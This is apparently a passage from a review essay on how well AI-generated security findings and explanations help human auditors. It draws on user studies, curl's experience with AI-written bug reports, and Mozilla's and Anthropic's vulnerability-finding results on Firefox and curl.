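The difference between novices and experts fits the idea that help matters more when the task is harder to do alone. The vulnerability suggestions show the opposite case, where checking the help takes about as much work as doing the analysis alone. To refute a false suggestion, an analyst has to work through the function and everything that limits its input. In about 20% of sessions, people pursued a false idea from the model, such as a buffer overflow that did not exist, and this made them take up to twice as long.

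Experts had little trust in the vulnerability feature but often followed its false leads anyway. A tool can therefore influence reviewers even when they rate their trust in it as low. It was also the only feature whose use correlated with worse final understanding, though people who were already confused may have used it more often.

The model's help also led participants to produce about 66% more comments, names and other notes. Notes that participants wrote themselves were associated with better understanding, but notes from the model were not. EURECOM suggests that naming things is part of how analysts think, so automating it may remove some of the benefit. Another possible explanation is that people write more notes once they understand the program.

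The most successful participants tended to ask for a summary when they first opened a function and then renamed things by hand. Their rate of understanding was about 63% higher than that of people who asked late or repeatedly. This suggests that a code auditor could use the explanation to get oriented and then do the analysis themselves. But participants chose their own strategies, so the strategy may not have caused the difference.

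### Developers who already knew the code

In *Closing the Gap*, Steenhoek, Sivaraman and colleagues (2024) gave 17 Microsoft developers a tool called DeepVulGuard to run on code they worked on. A small model detected possible flaws, and GPT-4 filtered its alerts and explained those that remained. Checking these findings took little effort because the developers already knew the code.

On a benchmark, 80% of the tool's alerts were correct, but in use, the developers considered only 18% of 51 alerts useful and free of significant problems. Missing context was the main cause of false alarms. In one case, the tool warned that an attacker could redirect users to a malicious website, but the developer knew the address came from a database that outsiders could not change.

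Only 53% of the developers said they trusted the alerts, and 30% said they lost trust after repeated false alarms. Their knowledge of the project probably helped them recognize these errors more than the explanations did, since an explanation that lacked the same context as the alert could not have revealed the mistake. An outside auditor would have to find the database before being able to judge the same alert.

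A more basic problem was the length of the explanations. Complaints that they were too long made up 42% of the comments about them, and one developer reported usually stopping after one or two lines. A reader who stops there can't check the claims in the rest. The study had no control group and no independent check of which alerts were real, so we can't tell from it whether shorter explanations would have led to better decisions. The models were also from 2024 or earlier, and current ones would probably raise fewer false alarms.

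### What professionals gained

*Large Language Models for Secure Code Assessment* (2024) reports the most positive result. In a study with 22 professional developers, those who used CodeGuardian, an editor extension based on a language model, were twice as accurate as a control group and took half the time. The extension both finds and describes vulnerabilities, so the gain may come from the detection, since a developer who is told which line is wrong can do well without reading the explanation.

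An experiment on ordinary code review was less encouraging. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) had 29 developers review programs with or without a review already written for them. Those given a ChatGPT review found more low-severity problems, but there was no other significant difference in the number of problems found. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) adds that the generated reviews shifted people's attention but did not save time, raise confidence or increase the number of serious problems found. For a security audit, the shift in attention matters most, because a clear explanation of a small flaw may keep a reviewer from looking for a large one elsewhere in the file.

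Some studies omit an outcome needed to interpret their other results. In *LLM-Driven Adaptive Source-Sink Identification and False Positive Mitigation for Static Analysis*, Lin (2025) had 12 professional developers sort alerts with an ordinary analyser and with one that used a language model to remove false alarms. With the language model, the average time per alert fell from 42.3 to 29.1 seconds, and trust rose from 2.7 to 4.1 out of 5. Lin does not report how many alerts the developers judged correctly. They may have been faster and more trusting because the alerts were better, or because they had stopped checking.

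No published trial appears to have given professional security auditors the same findings with and without explanations and measured their verdicts. The reverse-engineering study comes closest, but its 24 experts worked on compiled programs and had a whole set of AI features. The theory gives reasons to expect either result for auditors. They can check a claim about a buffer quickly, which should protect them from bad explanations, but they can also often find the flaw themselves, so the explanation adds less.

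### Making the check cheaper

Two-sided arguments are an obvious thing to test with code reviewers. For an alleged overflow, such an argument could name both the missing length check and the caller that might perform it, which would tell reviewers where to look. But the auditing agent in AEGIS, which reads such arguments, wrongly cleared many vulnerable functions, so human reviewers might also give too much weight to the case for safety.

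A tool can also do part of the check instead of the reader. EVIDENT, the system in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026), has a language model collect the relevant code and build a small test environment around it. Frama-C, a static analyser, and not the model, then determines whether the reported error can occur in that environment.

The researchers tested EVIDENT on 200 warnings about Android kernel drivers, of which 40 were confirmed bugs. Depending on the language model, it removed 48.8% to 63.8% of the 160 false alarms and kept all 40 bugs. When language models made the final decision instead, every model tested dismissed at least one real bug. EVIDENT also found a confirmed vulnerability that both a model-based filter and human reviewers had missed. People would still have to examine the cases that the automatic check could not settle, which include the real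 bugs and the remaining 58 to 82 false alarms.

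## What maintainers report about AI-written findings

Open-source maintainers receive AI-written findings every day, and some publish how many turn out to be real. One of the longest public records comes from curl, a widely used program and library for transferring data over the internet. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, has written about AI-assisted security reports since January 2024. *The I in LLM stands for intelligence* (2024) describes people who gave curl code to a language model and forwarded the output as a vulnerability report. Stenberg thought AI might one day find real flaws but had not yet seen good examples. False reports delayed other fixes, because developers put security first and stopped other work to investigate.

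In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025) reported receiving about two submissions a week. By early July, about 5% of that year's submissions had described genuine vulnerabilities, and about 20% were "AI slop", his term for worthless reports written by a model. The other three quarters were neither, so AI was not the only source of bad reports. However, he suspected its use in more of them than he could prove.

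His list of AI slop includes several reports of buffer overflows in `strcpy`, which has as bad a reputation as `sprintf`. Another report concerns an overflow in a test server. Curl's disclosure policy would exclude that report even if it were accurate, because nobody should use test code in production.

curl had paid for valid reports since 2019, and by July 2025 it had spent more than $90,000 on 81 vulnerabilities. Stenberg puts the total number of reports at almost 600 in just over six years, so roughly one in seven was genuine. As the share fell, he considered charging a refundable fee for submissions, but thought it hostile for an open project. The project ended the bounty on 1 February 2026 instead.

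The curl project also received good AI-assisted work during the same period. In *A new breed of analyzers* (2025), Stenberg describes lists of more than 400 suspected issues from two researchers, with few obvious false positives. The value of a report evidently depended on who used the tools and how, as well as on the year.

### Better reports, and more of them

By April 2026, the worthless reports had almost disappeared. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) put the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities at 15–16%, at or above its 2024 level. Nearly every report now involved AI, and more of the rejected reports described real bugs that weren't security problems. In one week that month, the project received seven reports and confirmed one (Stenberg's weekly email, April 11, 2026).

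When asked what curl had changed, Stenberg, posting as bagder, replied that the tools had changed and the project hadn't. But the project had just stopped paying for reports, which removed one reason to submit unchecked output. It had also moved its reporting to GitHub for about a month before returning to HackerOne, a platform for vulnerability reports. In another post, collected with *Scrutinize our assessments*, he wrote that the flood had mostly stopped after the bounty ended.

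Better tools probably still explain much of the improvement, because other projects saw it too, and a change in curl's rules can't explain that. In Stenberg's unscientific poll, people from the Linux kernel, Firefox, git, Python and many other projects reported the same trend. etn.se's *New problem* names maintainers of glibc, Vim and Node.js who agreed with him. Briefly's *AI slop got better, so now maintainers have more work* reports that Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux kernel developer, also saw less slop and more valid reports, and that small teams may struggle with the volume.

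Even so, "better tools" could mean newer models that find more real flaws, test them more carefully and describe them more clearly. The confirmation rate doesn't measure how much each of these improvements contributed, so it can't be used to judge the value of the explanations.

### What a report costs to review

In July 2025, Stenberg estimated that each report occupied three or four people for 30 minutes to three hours apiece, or 1.5 to 12 person-hours in total. At a confirmation rate of 5%, the team had to spend 30 to 240 person-hours reviewing 20 reports to find one vulnerability.

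Stenberg (2026) writes in *curl up 2026 summary* that curl was receiving more than one report a day by late May 2026. He has not published a new estimate of review time, so the second column below assumes that a report still took as long to review as before.

| | July 2025 | Spring 2026, same time per report |
|---|---|---|
| Reports per week | 2 | 7 |
| Share confirmed | 5% | 15% |
| Person-hours of review per week | 3–24 | 10.5–84 |
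| Person-hours of review per vulnerability | 30–240 | 10–80 |

On this assumption, each vulnerability took a third as much review as before, but the team's weekly load rose to three and a half times its previous level. The missing figure could change the result in either direction, because an input that triggers the flaw shortens review and a longer report lengthens it. The estimate also leaves out the work of fixing confirmed flaws and writing public advisories, and there were now far more of both.

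Stenberg was spending almost all his days on security reports, and his wife had raised concerns about his hours. In July 2026, the project accepted vulnerability reports only from customers with support contracts. By November it had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, the same number it had paid bounties for between 2019 and July 2025.

### Firefox and reports that come with a test

In February 2026, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to search nearly 6,000 C++ files of the Firefox browser over two weeks. After 20 minutes, the model reported a use-after-free bug in Firefox's JavaScript engine. One researcher reproduced it on a separate virtual machine with the latest version of Firefox, and two colleagues confirmed it. The team sent Mozilla, which makes Firefox, a description and a patch that Claude had written and the team had checked.

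By then, Claude had found 50 more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla asked Anthropic to send everything in bulk without validating each finding, even when nobody knew whether a crash mattered for security. Anthropic checked the first few findings by hand, but Mozilla's engineers did much of the later validation, so the Firefox reports are not a clean example of people checking findings before sending them.

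Of the 112 reports, 22 (20%) described vulnerabilities, 14 of them high-severity. That share is not much higher than curl's 15–16%. But Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team* counts the other 90 as bugs too, and Mozilla had fixed most of those by the time of the announcement. The announcement credits the reports' minimal test cases with letting Mozilla's security team reproduce each issue quickly. Engineers began adding fixes within hours.

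According to Anthropic, the Firefox team named three things that made the reports trustworthy: minimal test cases, detailed proofs of concept and candidate patches. The list does not include written explanations, although the first report contained one. A patch partly explains a finding, since it shows which code the reporter holds responsible.

Mozilla then built its own system. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes earlier attempts in which GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 only read the code and produced too many false positives to be practical. The new system writes and runs a test case for each suspected bug and drops those it can't reproduce. Using Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic at first gave only to selected organisations, the system found 271 bugs that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80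 moderate and 11 low.

In *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox*, Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead told Help Net Security that the team had seen fewer than 15 false positives. Most came from test cases that changed a condition an attacker could not, such as by turning on a setting meant for testing. These PoCs ran but relied on unrealistic assumptions, as did some in EVMbench.

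Mozilla credits both better models and better ways of using them, so its experience doesn't show how much each contributed. The flaws it describes are also unusually easy to test. For memory corruption, the agent has to keep working until the sanitizer reports an error.

### How 45 vulnerabilities became five

curl's experience with the same company's models was less impressive. In May 2026, someone with access to Mythos Preview scanned curl and sent the project a report with five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, curl's security team accepted one, of low severity. One of the others was an ordinary bug. The remaining three described behaviour that curl's documentation already mentions, so a reviewer who compared these claims only with the code might have accepted them. In June, an engineer from Trail of Bits finished a week's review of curl, presumably with OpenAI's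 models. It produced 22 issues of varying severity, and curl was treating one as a confirmed vulnerability when Stenberg wrote his weekly email of June 12, 2026.

A larger test came in November. OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service, scans open-source projects that have asked to take part. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the service's first delivery contained 45 alleged vulnerabilities, each with a reproducer (curl's word for a PoC).

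| Findings | Total | Accepted as vulnerabilities | Other bugs | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox, Opus 4.6 | 112 | 22 | 90 | 0 |
| curl, Mythos Preview | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| curl, OSS Scanner | 45 | 5 | 36 | 4 |

The Firefox row includes crashes that nobody had claimed were vulnerabilities, while both curl rows include only alleged vulnerabilities. In November, 41 of the models' 45 findings identified a real problem, and the models were wrong mainly about whether it was a security problem. Many of the bugs required conditions that no user had ever encountered, and a reproducer doesn't show how likely those conditions are.

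One of the 45 described curl's correct code as the flaw and recommended a change that would have introduced the reported vulnerability.

The acceptance rate is low partly because of curl's own standards, which the project had recently raised for low-severity flaws. Projects also differ in what they count as a vulnerability. Mozilla gives a harmless crash a low security rating, whereas curl usually doesn't treat a crash as a vulnerability if that is the worst a malicious server can cause.

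The definition of "valid" matters even more for Anthropic's own statistics. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. They judged 90.6% valid but confirmed only 62.4% as high or critical. By 2 November, Anthropic's dashboard showed that outside firms had reviewed 6,376 findings of all severities, of which 94.2% were valid. "Valid" includes duplicates of known bugs and real bugs that a maintainer is unlikely to fix because the project doesn't try to protect against them. By a similar standard, 91% of curl's 45 findings would count as valid instead of 11%.

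Of the 5,087 findings that Anthropic had sent to maintainers, 3,225 had not passed through this review, in some cases because maintainers asked for unchecked findings. Maintainers had fixed 629 of the 5,087 (12%). Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, had complained in June that almost none of the vulnerabilities had been patched and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without details. Anthropic had said in May that few were patched because many reports were recent, some projects fix flaws without announcing it, and maintainers were overloaded. A finding may therefore be correct even if it is unpatched. The dashboard also counts any response from a maintainer as an acknowledgement, so an acknowledged finding may still be wrong.

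OSS Scanner also led to the discovery of one of the most serious curl vulnerabilities in years, a use-after-free that could let a malicious server run code on a user's machine. Luna Tong of Anthropic reported it on 15 September with a complete environment for reproducing the attack, and curl confirmed it within hours. Stenberg recommends both the report and the reproducer to his readers. The project rated the flaw high but not critical, because a real attack would need an unlikely combination of conditions.

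### What maintainers think of the explanations

Stenberg considers AI tools better at explaining flaws than older analysers, and he praised the descriptions of about 20 ordinary bugs in the Mythos report. His main complaint is length. He found the OSS Scanner reports excessively long even for simple problems, and Microsoft's developers had a similar complaint about DeepVulGuard. Some of the suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often someone had to work through the text and write the fix.

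The Apache Software Foundation, which supports many open-source projects, was more positive about Mythos-based scans of two of them. Its *Security scanning at Foundation scale* calls the results "specific, well-reasoned, and detailed enough to provide value". This is weak evidence about the reasoning alone, because the praise covers the findings as a whole and a donation from Anthropic paid for the foundation's later work.

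To measure what an explanation adds, a project would have to receive findings from the same model, some with only a reproducer and others also with an explanation. None of these projects reports having tried this.

### Rules for AI-assisted reports

Projects and the people who report vulnerabilities to them now ask for much the same evidence. In his guide to good reports, Stenberg asks for a self-contained reproducer, because otherwise the maintainers have to write one. He also asks for the affected versions and a patch, even an imperfect one. Anthropic recommends that others who use language models to find vulnerabilities include test cases, proofs of concept and patches. In its own disclosure principles, it promises to send reports that a person has reviewed, with suggested fixes where possible, at a pace that maintainers can handle.

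Maintainers differ more on human checking. Mozilla was willing to take unvalidated crashes in bulk because it could test them itself. curl wants the reporter to understand the flaw. Stenberg asks for a short first paragraph written by a person, and says anyone who can't write it has more work to do before submitting. curl's policy tells people not to paste "massive, AI-generated explanations", though it sets no word limit.

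Stenberg now cares less about whether people disclose their use of AI. In May 2025, he proposed a project policy on AI in response to the growing number of bad reports (*AI guidelines*, 2025). His later guide says that the security team rarely cares how someone found a flaw and mainly wants to know whether it is real and how serious it is.

Platforms have weaker ways to enforce quality. HackerOne lowers a reporter's reputation when a project closes a report as "not applicable", but Stenberg points out that newcomers can open another account. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) suggests that AI tools could one day separate legitimate reports from slop.

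Since 26 October 2026, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly on GitHub, where anyone can question the explanation, test the reproducer or improve the patch. Attackers can read these reports too, sometimes weeks before a fixed version is available. Stenberg accepts that risk because the maintainers can no longer handle all the reports alone.
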